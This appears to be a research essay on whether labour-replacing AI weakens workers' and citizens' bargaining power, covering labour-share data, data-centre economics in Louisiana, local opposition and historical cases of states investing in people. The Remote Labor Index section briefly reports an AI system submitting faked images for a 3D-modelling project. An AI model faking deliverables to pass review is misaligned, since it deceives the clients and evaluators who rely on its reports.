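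Economists disagree about why labour's share of income fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the decline they found to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. That explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above one, but most of the estimates in the previous section were below one. Robert Lawrence avoids this problem by assuming that capital and labour are complements. In his account, technology made each worker more productive, so the effective supply of labour grew faster than the supply of capital, and labour's share fell. Elsby and colleagues instead stress imports of labour-intensive parts, which American firms began to buy from countries with lower wages.

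The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) compares two possible causes of the fall in labour's share of income since the pandemic, using differences across industries. It finds some role for technological change and less evidence that firms simply gained market power, although new technology may have given some firms more of it. Technological change includes ordinary software and machinery as well as AI, however.

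The New York economists think the recent decline in the labour share resembles earlier ones. Before 2000, the share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, and its path since 2020 has so far resembled the first part of that cycle. They also find that the decline happened within industries, with little shift in output from industries that pay out a large share of their income in wages to those that pay out a small share.

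Neither finding does much to rule out AI as a cause of the fall in the labour share. The study divides the economy into only fourteen sectors, so if customers moved from a retailer with many staff to one with automated warehouses, that would count as a change within retail. The cyclical pattern included a levelling-off, but the labour share fell by another percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026.

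Rising prices can also lower the labour share. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, so the labour cost of each unit of output rose by about 1.8%. The labour share still fell from 53.8% a year earlier (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S workers just took home their smallest share of capital since 1947*), so firms must have raised their prices by more than 1.8%. An oil shock can produce this result without any new machines, if firms raise their prices and wages lag behind.

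Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the falling labour share largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to capital spending, a decade of ordinary automation and restrained hiring after the pandemic. This doesn't reassure him about the future, because he sees no reason why the labour share should stop falling at 50%.

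Other economists blame automation more directly. Raymond Robertson, a labour economist at Texas A&M University, told Rogelberg that it is replacing people "bit by bit", and Scheid (2026) attributes the squeeze on workers at least partly to the adoption of AI. The productivity data give this view only weak support. Total factor productivity, which measures output growth beyond what extra labour and capital can explain, grew by 0.8% in 2025, down from 1.5% the year before. Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that AI was raising output per worker because firms were buying so much equipment, and not yet because it made production more efficient. Productivity later grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, which might be the first sign of a change, but over the whole year it rose by 2.4%, almost the same as the average since late 2019.

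### Krugman's case against the data centres

AI could also hurt workers without doing anyone's job, by absorbing money that would otherwise have equipped them. The sums are large enough to take this seriously. Roytburg reports that in the summer of 2026, US net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, were running at $450 billion a year, up from about $50 billion through 2023. The imported machines alone cost about 1.4% of the country's gross income. AI companies used to pay for such purchases out of their earnings. Liberty Street Economics (2026) reported that in late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash their operations brought in, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt.

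Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, argues that this spending is "crowding out" other investment. When an economy is close to full employment, the supply of credit is limited, so a surge of borrowing by AI companies raises interest rates for everybody. Housebuilders and manufacturers then cancel projects. The higher rates barely affect the AI companies, because their chips lose value so fast that interest is a small part of the cost. For a chip that loses 30% of its value a year, raising the interest rate from 4% to 6% increases the annual cost of owning it from 34% to 36% of the price. For a building that loses 2% a year, the same rise increases the cost from 6% to 8%, or by a third.

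Krugman reports that investment in information technology has risen as a share of GDP since the beginning of 2023, while all other investment has fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment also rose, mostly because foreign investors supplied the money. He finds no similar inflow now.

Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, estimates how many fewer jobs result when investment goes to data centres instead of other industries. A typical large data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, by an estimate he takes from the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, and employs between 50 and 150 people once it is running. The average American worker uses about $700,000 of buildings and equipment, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend over $10 trillion on data centres through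 2032. Krugman calculates that this spending will support roughly ten million fewer jobs than the same investment in other industries would. He expects weaker demand for labour to hold down wages and shift economic power further towards owners, but he does not predict ten million more unemployed.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but the figure of ten million is probably too high. It compares $10 trillion of spending over several years with the $700,000 of equipment a worker has at a given moment, and much of that spending is on chips that will be nearly worthless by 2032. If companies spread the spending evenly from 2026 to 2032 and everything lost 30% of its value a year, they would own about $4.4 trillion of equipment by the end of 2032, enough to support some six million jobs elsewhere. Data centres also take many people to build. Roytburg cites a manager in Chicago who told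 the Federal Reserve that the industry would be in recession without them. The fall in other investment since 2023 may also have causes besides AI, which cannot be ruled out from two lines on a chart.

Even if Krugman is right, his mechanism supports only part of the argument about labour-replacing AI. The general argument concerns a world in which industries no longer need people, whereas his mechanism weakens workers only while the spending boom lasts. If the boom ended, interest rates would fall and other industries, which would still need people, could start to invest again.

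### How much paid work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index measures that more directly, by giving AI systems real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 240 projects supplied by 358 freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and web applications, and are worth more than $144,000 in total, according to 新智元's Chinese-language article *AI打工大排行* (2026). They took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Human judges compare each AI system's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

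When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had reached 16.1%. In November, the release accompanying Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of its nearest rivals. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

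The July result reflected changes to the test as well as better models. The testers had added a second AI agent that played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for other models. The average project was worth about $600. If Fable 5 had used its full budget every time and succeeded in 16.1% of cases, each acceptable project would have cost about $930, more than the freelancer charged. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360. Replacing the freelancer starts to make financial sense somewhere between those two success rates.

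Someone still has to check which projects are acceptable, and AI is bad at that. When the Center for AI Safety tried automated judges, the judges overstated one AI model's score almost threefold. In one 3D-modelling project, an AI system submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A client who must check every delivery this carefully saves less than the freelancer's full fee.

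The index also covers a narrow part of the economy. Each project starts with a written brief and ends with a set of files, so the index leaves out nursing, teaching, sales calls and most of what managers do. Success at such projects also doesn't make a system a good employee. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six included both models named in the title, one of which had finished two fifths of the freelance projects.

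So far, AI has had less economic effect on physical work, and it mainly threatens people who work at a computer. Anthropic's announcement mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but doing well on tests is still far from replacing workers. If robots were replacing factory workers in large numbers, output per hour in manufacturing would be rising quickly. Instead, it fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and it has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, compared with a long-term rate of 2.0%. Factory workers' hours have declined by just 0.2% a year over the same period.

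### The missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) puts the actual number at about 31.9 million, 4.5% below the trend figure of 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass report attributes the gap to slower hiring, not layoffs.

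The drop of 700,000 was observed, but the other 800,000 jobs are "missing" only if the old trend would have continued. Many firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this ever since, and higher interest rates also discourage hiring. The researchers mention both explanations. The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause, at least at first, because the systems on sale in April 2023 were far weaker than the one that completed 2.5% of freelance projects two and a half years later.

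The best evidence that AI is involved is a comparison between industries. In industries that use AI widely, the share of vacancies for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed across the broader economy. Interest rates alone can't easily explain this difference unless the industries that adopted AI are also unusually sensitive to them, as technology companies, which hired heavily in 2021, may well be. If Krugman is right that AI spending has pushed up interest rates, AI also indirectly caused some of the job losses from expensive credit, although no AI system is doing that work.

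### Have workers become less necessary?

Most human work has kept its market value so far. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American business rose by 0.7% more than consumer prices, and employers paid for 0.2% more hours of work. Whatever the labour share, a general strike would still halt most production, unlike in Restrepo's fully automated economy.

Some evidence supports the modest form of the claim, that firms gain less from people than they used to. American businesses increased their output by 2.6% over that year with almost no additional hours of work. An employer who can grow without hiring has less reason to outbid competitors for staff, so applicants lose bargaining power even if nobody loses a job. But AI is only one of several possible causes, and output also grows this way in ordinary recoveries. The figures are also very weak evidence about governments,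 which can still need taxpayers and voters whatever firms do.

Income statistics would be a poor early warning of a shift from people to machines. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%, while the labour share moved by about one percentage point. Firms take time to reorganise around a new technology, and in Restrepo's model the labour share can stay high for many years and then fall very fast. Better evidence would come from the industries that use AI most. If hours and total pay there fell while output kept growing, and total factor productivity growth sped up instead of slowing as it did in 2025, high interest rates and the pandemic hiring spree would no longer be good explanations for the fall.

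## Who owns the data centres, and what do the owners still need from people?

An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI pays an AI company, which pays the owner of a data centre, who in turn pays for chips, buildings and electricity. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect control over this supply chain to end up with a few players: the AI labs, the states where they operate, and the companies that supply raw materials, chips, robots and power. Whether those players could safely ignore everyone else depends on what they still need from people who don't work for them.

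### From chip design to a working data centre

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google designs its own. Both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside each processor.

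The finished chips need a building with power, cooling and network connections. For example, Louisiana's tax exemption for data centres, *RS 47:305.73*, covers servers and network switches, substations, batteries and backup generators, chillers and cooling towers, systems for reusing water, and fibre-optic cable. Many competing manufacturers sell this equipment. Robots also need motors, gears and sensors, and Chinese companies make a large share of those.

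Some of these links can be expanded quickly by spending more money. Land is the easiest, because even one of the world's largest data centres fits on about five square miles of farmland. More spending also increases the supply of chips, but a new chip factory takes years to build and few companies know how to run one. Epoch AI estimates that AI investment is already close to $1 trillion a year, and argues that building compute much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

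Electricity is harder to buy quickly, because a data centre needs power stations, transmission lines and permission to connect. In New York, projects asking for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. Projects accounting for more than eight of those gigawatts had joined the queue in 2025. A company can pay for its own gas plant, but a regulator still has to approve it, and residents can vote for or against the officials who decide.

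### Five companies own most of the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, around three quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four depend mainly on Nvidia. These figures miss some owners, so the true concentration may be a little lower.

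The companies best known for their AI models are often tenants. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, converting every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100s:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
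| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent most of what they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Some owners rent to their competitors, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. Drago and Laine expect AI labs to become the new rentiers, collecting a fee on all economic activity, but a lab that rents its compute has to share that fee with the owner. If data centres stay scarcer than good models, their owners could take most of the income.

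Ownership is also a poor guide to location, since an American company can put its chips in another country. The available national figures don't show where the chips are either. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute behind the notable models in Epoch's database, but he assigns each model to its developers' countries, regardless of where the chips were.

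### Fifty billion dollars for a thousand jobs

Meta is building its largest data centre, Hyperion, in Richland Parish, one of the poorest parishes (counties) in Louisiana. About 20,000 people live there. Meta started construction in December 2024 and announced a much larger plan in July 2026. The figures for the expanded plan come from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, and most of those for the original plan come from the agency's first announcement of the project.

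| | Original plan | Expanded plan |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | more than $50 billion |
| Computing capacity | more than 2 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts |
| Construction workers at peak | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Permanent jobs | 500 | about 1,000 |
| Investment per permanent job | $20 million | $50 million |

The extra $40 billion brings only 500 more permanent jobs, or one for every $80 million invested. The state also expects 1,900 indirect jobs in the region. Even if all of those appear, the investment comes to about $17 million per job.

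The computers' five gigawatts, excluding cooling, would supply about four million average American homes at Epoch's conversion rate. That is enough for about 4,000 homes per permanent employee. The local utility, Entergy, plans ten gas plants to supply the site.

A factory needs far less capital to employ someone. Louisiana Economic Development's *Semi Annual Mega Fund and Rapid Response Fund Report* (2026) includes a ConAgra food plant in the same parish, announced in 2009, which cost between $211 million and $256 million for a planned 500 to 600 jobs, or about $0.4 million per job. The 2024 edition lists a more capital-intensive steel plant, built by Benteler, at $892 million for 675 jobs, or $1.3 million each. Hyperion needs nearly 40 times as much capital per job as the steel plant and more than 100 times as much as the food plant. Inflation exaggerates the difference, but even if the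 factories had cost twice as much, the ratios would be about 19 and nearly 60.

Hyperion may provide more permanent jobs for its cost than is typical in its industry. Krugman calculates that a typical training data centre costs between $55 million and $164 million per permanent job.

### What Louisiana gave up and what the parish received

A company qualifies for the Louisiana exemption by swearing that it will create at least 50 permanent jobs and invest at least $200 million. It then pays no state or local sales tax on data centre equipment and construction for 20 years, although Meta still pays a 1% local tax. The state can renew the agreement for another ten years. The exemption also covers replacements and upgrades, so a company that replaced its chips every five years would buy four sets tax-free in the first 20 years.

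There is no official estimate of the tax relief's total cost. Fortune (2026) cites a Sherwood News analysis that put Meta's relief at $3.3 billion, assuming a 9.56% tax rate on $35 billion of chips. The announced investment in the site was then only $10 billion, so it probably leaves out much of the computing equipment, and the true capital per job is probably even higher. For the 500 permanent jobs in the original plan, the relief comes to $6.6 million per job, enough to pay a $93,000 salary for about 70 years.

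Meta can also get a discount on its local property taxes. For the second phase, the radio station KPEL reports a 60% discount by 2032 if Meta adds 300 permanent jobs with salaries of about $93,000 or more, one and a half times the state average. The discount rises to 80% at 500 jobs. According to News From The States, the legislature's fiscal staff had warned that the law set no limit on the cost of the sales tax relief and could shrink the tax base "for many years".

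These sums overstate Louisiana's loss if Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the state says it would have. Lake (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* that Louisiana's economic development secretary recalled Meta's message as "If you don't have this, we will not consider your state". Even then, a tougher negotiator might have got more for the state.

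Richland Parish collected $21.3 million in sales tax in the year to July 2025, according to Richland Today's *Meta site impact felt in Richland Parish*. It collected another $42.9 million in the first nine months of the next fiscal year, and Meta made a separate tax payment of $22.4 million in May 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in the Pelican Institute's *For the Children?*. Those two sums come to more than $3,200 per resident. A regional development official told Louisiana Radio Network (2026) that the parish collected $38 million in sales tax in the first quarter of 2026 alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with the nine-month total, because it would leave only about $5 million for the other six months, less than half the usual amount.

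A local ordinance directs the proceeds of the 1% tax to school employees. Teachers' annual bonuses rose from $10,000 to as much as $50,000, in a state where the average teacher earns under $57,000. The school superintendent says this is the first year in his 30-year career that every teacher the district interviewed was fully certified (Meta, 2026, the company's own account of the project).

This is a counterexample to the strong claim that income from machines gives nobody a reason to spend on people. Meta will hire few of these teachers' pupils, but the schools got the money because local rules directed it to them. The bonuses may not last, because most of the revenue comes from purchases during construction. Lake quotes a director of the local chamber of commerce who expects the revenue to be "somewhat temporary".

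### What the owners can't supply themselves

Meta needs thousands of electricians, welders and drivers to build Hyperion. The owner of a local coach company says most of his drivers at the site now earn more than $80,000, nearly twice the region's median income of $42,000. Meta is also giving $5 million to a community college to train residents for data centre jobs. Its need for workers gives Meta an ordinary incentive to invest in people, but the donation equals 0.01% of the project's cost. Officials expect construction to end by 2036, and most of the workers will lose their leverage then, or sooner if robots can do the work.

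Owners also need the law to protect their property for as long as they hold it. Meta sold roughly 80% of the data centre to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital in a financing deal, and Blue Owl's stake is worth little unless courts enforce its contracts. A 20-year tax exemption also depends on future governments honouring it.

Louisiana worked around a limit on tax legislation to meet Meta's demands. *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center* (2025) explains that the legislature couldn't take up tax bills in its 2024 regular session. But the state already had a tax rebate for rural broadband equipment, and lawmakers expanded it that year to include data centres, according to Mckendry, a reporter for the news service The Center Square.

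Meta needed a state's cooperation, but that state didn't have to be Louisiana. If a Louisiana site is worth $2 billion more to a company than the best site elsewhere, the state can charge up to $2 billion in extra tax before the company leaves. If Mississippi then offers an equally good site, neither state can charge extra tax, and each has a reason to undercut the other. At least 36 states offer tax breaks for data centres, which cost Virginia $1.9 billion a year and Georgia $2.6 billion, according to Fortune.

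The company loses bargaining power once the data centre is built, because it can't move the building. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year. At that rate, $35 billion of chips left without power for a year would lose about $10 billion in value. A regulator or judge who can delay a gas plant therefore has considerable leverage over the owner, even if no local residents work at the site.

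The obvious response for owners is to gain influence over the regulator. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that heavy investment in fixed assets has given the technology industry a stronger interest in regulatory capture, meaning control of regulators by the companies they regulate. Something close to this happened in Louisiana, although the company involved was the utility, Entergy. Hawkins (2026) found in *Tracked changes* that an Entergy vice-president had twice written or suggested changes to motions for members of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates the company. The motions favoured Meta and the carmaker Hyundai.

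### Residents who bargain without working there

Few people in a typical community will work at the local data centre, so disputes over new sites are a partial test of whether people can bargain without supplying labour. Recent votes suggest that they can. By 4 November 2026, Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). These votes don't represent the whole country, because they took place only where the issue had already reached the ballot. But a Gallup poll in March 2026 found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant.

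Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first anti-data-centre referendum in the United States in April 2026, and voters approved restrictions on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Boise, Idaho, banned new "mega data centers" a week after the November elections, although it had no applications for any. In Memphis, a proposed 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 city council vote, and opponents of data centres had to settle for a 135-day one.

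Opponents' largest win was in New York, where on 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) called it the first statewide moratorium. Opponents in Maine got a similar bill through the legislature, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state laws.

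A community can also use the threat of refusal to get better terms. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, where officials were worried about water, the developer Hut 8 agreed to spend $16 million on the parish's water system and to design a cooling system that recirculates its water. The parish president told Mckendry that without that design the project "would have never happened". Hut 8's payments in place of property tax could reach $90 million a year once the site is finished, according to the television station WBRZ.

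Opponents in Richland Parish have had much less success. They worry mainly about electricity bills. Meta has agreed to pay for all ten gas plants, and the governor, Jeff Landry, says other customers will save about $2.6 billion over 20 years. Consumer advocates reply that those customers could have to pay for the plants if Meta left before its 20-year power contract ended (WRKF, *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project*, 2026). In February 2026 the Public Service Commission declined to investigate whether Meta's deal with Blue Owl had increased that risk. In August it voted 3–1 against letting critics subpoena information about the project's jobs and power demand, overruling an independent judge's recommendation (McEwen, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*, 2026).

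One of the gas plants has since gone over budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*). The commission plans to vote on seven more gas plants on 16 December. Local groups have asked a court to stop the vote, complaining that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). Opponents have had some effect on policy, since Landry ordered new rules in June to protect electricity customers from the cost of future projects.

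Timing explains part of the difference. A community has the most leverage before construction starts, when a refusal can still send the company elsewhere. In Louisiana, dozens of officials involved in large development deals signed nondisclosure agreements, and many Richland residents felt that the main decisions had been made before they understood the project's size. Tenants fared worst. Rents rose as construction workers arrived, and some landlords tried to evict people. Erika James, a mother of two who grew up in the parish, said there was nowhere to go "if you can't pay triple prices". Tenants had nothing comparable to the ordinance that gave school employees a share of the money.

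Electricity prices were also an issue in the elections of November 2025, especially in states with large new data centres, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit polls showed how many people had voted on that issue. Companies can often respond to a local defeat by building in the next county, but that gets harder as refusals spread. Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. If enough places refuse, the remaining ones can charge companies more to build there.

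So people who supply almost none of a data centre's labour can still stop one or make its owner pay. But they do it through votes and planning law, and a higher level of government can take those powers away. Like the success of pensioners, these disputes can't show how a government would treat voters if it needed nobody's work or taxes.

### Governments, borders and chips

A national government has more control over compute than a city does. It can tax, inspect or seize a data centre on its territory, or cut off its power. It can also control exports. Since 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of many advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover some chips made abroad with American technology, including chips made in Taiwan.

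Export controls work because only a few companies can carry out certain steps in the supply chain. The most advanced chip-printing machines all come from one Dutch company, whereas a government that wanted to control the supply of chillers would have to watch hundreds of manufacturers. A few governments therefore have power over these companies, which have power over their own customers for the same reason.

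A country that can't import new chips keeps its old ones, but if they lose 30% of their value a year, less than a fifth of that value is left after five years. A country that seized a foreign company's data centre would have the same problem, because the company would stop sending replacements. But controls on chip sales have weaknesses. A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them in a third country unless the rules also cover rentals, and the controls give the excluded country a strong reason to develop its own chips. Huawei's chips already appear in Epoch's ownership figures.

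Countries with few data centres can still bargain if they control something the owners can't easily get elsewhere. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC and South Korea has two of the main memory manufacturers. A country that offers only land and sunshine competes with dozens of others, as Louisiana does, and would do better if they all agreed on a minimum tax. Large markets can set conditions for companies that want to sell there, but that leverage would shrink if AI reduced their consumers' incomes. A poor country without a scarce mineral, a large market or powerful allies would have little to bargain with. Such countries have usually attracted foreign companies with cheap labour, and labour-replacing AI would take away most of that labour's value.

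## Why have states invested in their people?

In 1841, fewer than one in twenty working men in England had a job that strictly required literacy. The share of English children between 5 and 14 who attended primary school rose from 11% in 1855 to almost three quarters by 1900. The argument about labour-replacing AI depends on what caused changes like this. Industry's need for literate workers is one possible cause, but churches, generals, frightened aristocrats and politicians looking for votes also pressed for schools, welfare or a wider franchise. AI would not affect all of their motives in the same way.

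### Factories that needed readers

*Das Human-Kapital* (Galor and Moav, 2006) gives the fullest version of the labour explanation. Early in the Industrial Revolution, a factory owner gained more from another machine than from a literate worker. As machines accumulated, each additional one earned less, and owners gained more from workers who could read drawings and follow written instructions.

Owners could have trained their own staff, but a trained worker can leave for a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that manufacturers who founded schools would do so "in order that others may reap the benefit". Manufacturers therefore wanted the state to pay for schools. They also had a reason to want schooling for every child, because a tenth year of schooling adds less to one child's skills than a first year adds to another's.

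In Galor and Moav's model, capitalists and workers both want the state to start funding schools once

$$w\gamma>R$$

Here *w* is the wage for a unit of skilled labour, *γ* is the skill added by the first pound spent on schooling, and *R* is what the same pound would earn if invested in machines. In the model, machines and skill complement each other, so as machines accumulate, *w* rises and *R* falls until schools become worth paying for.

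Labour-replacing AI would break that link. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, where output is a sum of compute and labour, adding compute doesn't raise the wage. If technical progress lets a pound buy ten times as much compute, *R* rises tenfold while *w* stays the same. Schools would have to become ten times as effective to remain as good an investment relative to compute.

Galor and Moav tested their theory on a parliamentary vote. The Balfour Act of 1902 created state secondary schools in England, and among 455 MPs, those from counties with more skill-intensive employment were more likely to support it. This result is fragile. The vote split mostly along party lines, with Conservatives 155 to 3 in favour and Liberals 98 to 19 against, though many on both sides abstained. After Galor and Moav controlled for party, religion and nation, less than half of the original effect remained,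 and it was significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard that one in ten tests would meet by chance if there were no effect.

They reply that skilled counties were also more likely to elect Conservatives, so part of the effect works through which party they elected. That is possible, but their measure of skilled work includes shops, banks and the professions as well as engineering, so it may reflect middle-class parents who wanted secondary schools for their own children. Religion also mattered, because Protestants outside the Church of England objected to the role the Act gave it in education.

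The timing of the reforms is better evidence. Parliament made elementary schooling a public responsibility in 1870, and more than half of children were in primary school before the reform of 1884 gave workers a majority in all urban constituencies. Working-class voters therefore can't have forced the policy on everyone else. Industrialists may have driven it, but they are one candidate among several.

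### Why Prussian lords freed their serfs

The need for skilled work may also have helped end serfdom. A lord can make a serf dig by watching him and threatening to beat him, but this works badly when the job requires care. *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* (Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2024) argues that landowners who had invested in industry freed their workers because free workers would make better use of the machinery.

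Prussia abolished serfdom in law in 1807, but serfs still had to negotiate with their lords to buy themselves out of labour duties, which took decades in many places. Ashraf and colleagues compared 261 counties. They measured nobles' industrial capital by the number of water mills per person in 1819, since nobles owned almost all the mills. In counties with more mills per person, a larger share of serfs were freed between 1821 and 1848. A difference of one standard deviation in mills went with a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the share freed.

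The link between mills and emancipation shrank by more than half and lost its statistical significance when Ashraf and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same province. They point out that this comparison discards useful differences between regions. But the link would also weaken in this comparison if some regional characteristic had produced both the mills and the emancipation.

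The evidence on prices is stronger. Lords in counties with more mills accepted lower payments from their serfs, and this also held within provinces. If serfs had simply been keener to leave because they had better jobs elsewhere, they would have been willing to pay more.

Ashraf and colleagues also measured how much each rival cause contributed to the variation that their statistical model could explain:

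| Possible cause | Measure | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| Lords' industrial capital | Water mills | 10.8% |
| Better options for serfs elsewhere | Urbanisation | 9.5% |
| Abundance of labour | Population density | 4.3% |
| Fear of revolution | Number of uprisings | 0.6% |
| Enlightenment ideas | Noble estates owned by commoners | 0.4% |
| Foreign reforms | Napoleonic occupation | 0.3% |

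Geography, family size and other background variables account for the remaining 74%. The table explains fairly well why some Prussian counties moved faster than others, but it explains little about why Prussia abolished serfdom, because the national reform of 1807 applied to all counties. Napoleon's threat helped to bring about that reform. Peasants also rarely rebelled between the reform and the revolution of 1848, so these data could not have shown much effect from rebellions.

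### Armies that needed soldiers

Before railways, an army lived largely off the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses the army sizes of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to compare wartime armies before and after 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways. The later armies were about two million men larger. The share of the population under arms rose by 2.1 percentage points, from an 18th-century average of 1.6%. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, made no detectable difference across the thirteen powers.

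A state that wanted millions of soldiers had to draft the middle classes along with the poor, and often had to offer something in return. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of explanations for democracy, reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking mass warfare to progressive taxes and the welfare state, but their own data cover only armies and recruitment.

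In *Education and Military Rivalry*, Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019) combined 150 years of European data with postwar data from many more countries, and found that states under military threat invested more in education. Democracies tended to invest less. But the threat may not have caused the investment, because an ambitious government might both quarrel with its neighbours and build schools. In a web appendix, they try to address this problem by predicting whether a country has a rival from its neighbours' rivalries with third countries, which its government probably didn't cause. Those rivalries are only a weak predictor, so the analysis doesn't establish that military threats caused the extra schooling.

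The same reform can often support both the military and the industrial explanation. By the early 1880s France had made primary schooling free, compulsory and secular. Galor and Moav credit industrialists who were worried about foreign competition, but France had also lost a war to Prussia ten years earlier. Britain fits the military explanation less well, because it made elementary schooling a public responsibility in 1870 but did not introduce conscription until 1916.

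Mass armies have since gone out of use. Onorato and colleagues find that wartime armies shrank after 1970 as precision weapons spread, although this estimate relies on only a few wars. Rich democracies have nevertheless kept their schools and pensions for the half century since, even though one reason for investing in people had faded. This precedent is only mildly encouraging, because those states still needed nearly everyone's work and taxes.

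### Rulers who feared revolution

Earl Grey, the British prime minister behind the electoral reform of 1832, is supposed to have said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In 2000, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed a theory that governments extend the vote for this reason. A government facing an angry crowd can promise poor relief, but everyone knows it can break the promise once the crowd goes home. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable because voters can enforce it later.

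*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) estimates how long a government remains at risk of revolution. In Ova's model, people revolt only after a sharp break in their living standards, and they gradually get used to the change. If half of the shock wears off every 1.4 to 3.1 years, the chance of a revolution disappears after roughly four to nine years. These numbers are speculative because they come from research on happiness, not from measurements of revolts. But if the danger is nearly that brief, protesters have a good reason to demand the vote instead of a payment.

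Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory that governments extend the vote to avert revolution, using data from European countries between 1820 and 1938. They found that governments were more likely to extend the vote when revolutions had recently broken out abroad. Foreign revolutions help separate the effect of fear from that of workers' productivity, because a revolution in Paris can frighten ministers in another capital without making that country's workers more productive.

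Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind modern democracy, mostly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This objection is weak because rioters can burn barns and workers can stop paying taxes without owning guns, and a government may give way to either. Von Knebel's review also focuses on reforms led by rulers and leaves out revolutions, which made other rulers afraid.

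Fear of unrest can lead rulers to provide welfare as well as extend the vote. In the 1880s Bismarck introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in Germany while banning socialist organisations. The state's need for labour does not easily explain old-age pensions, because most of the money goes to people who have stopped working.

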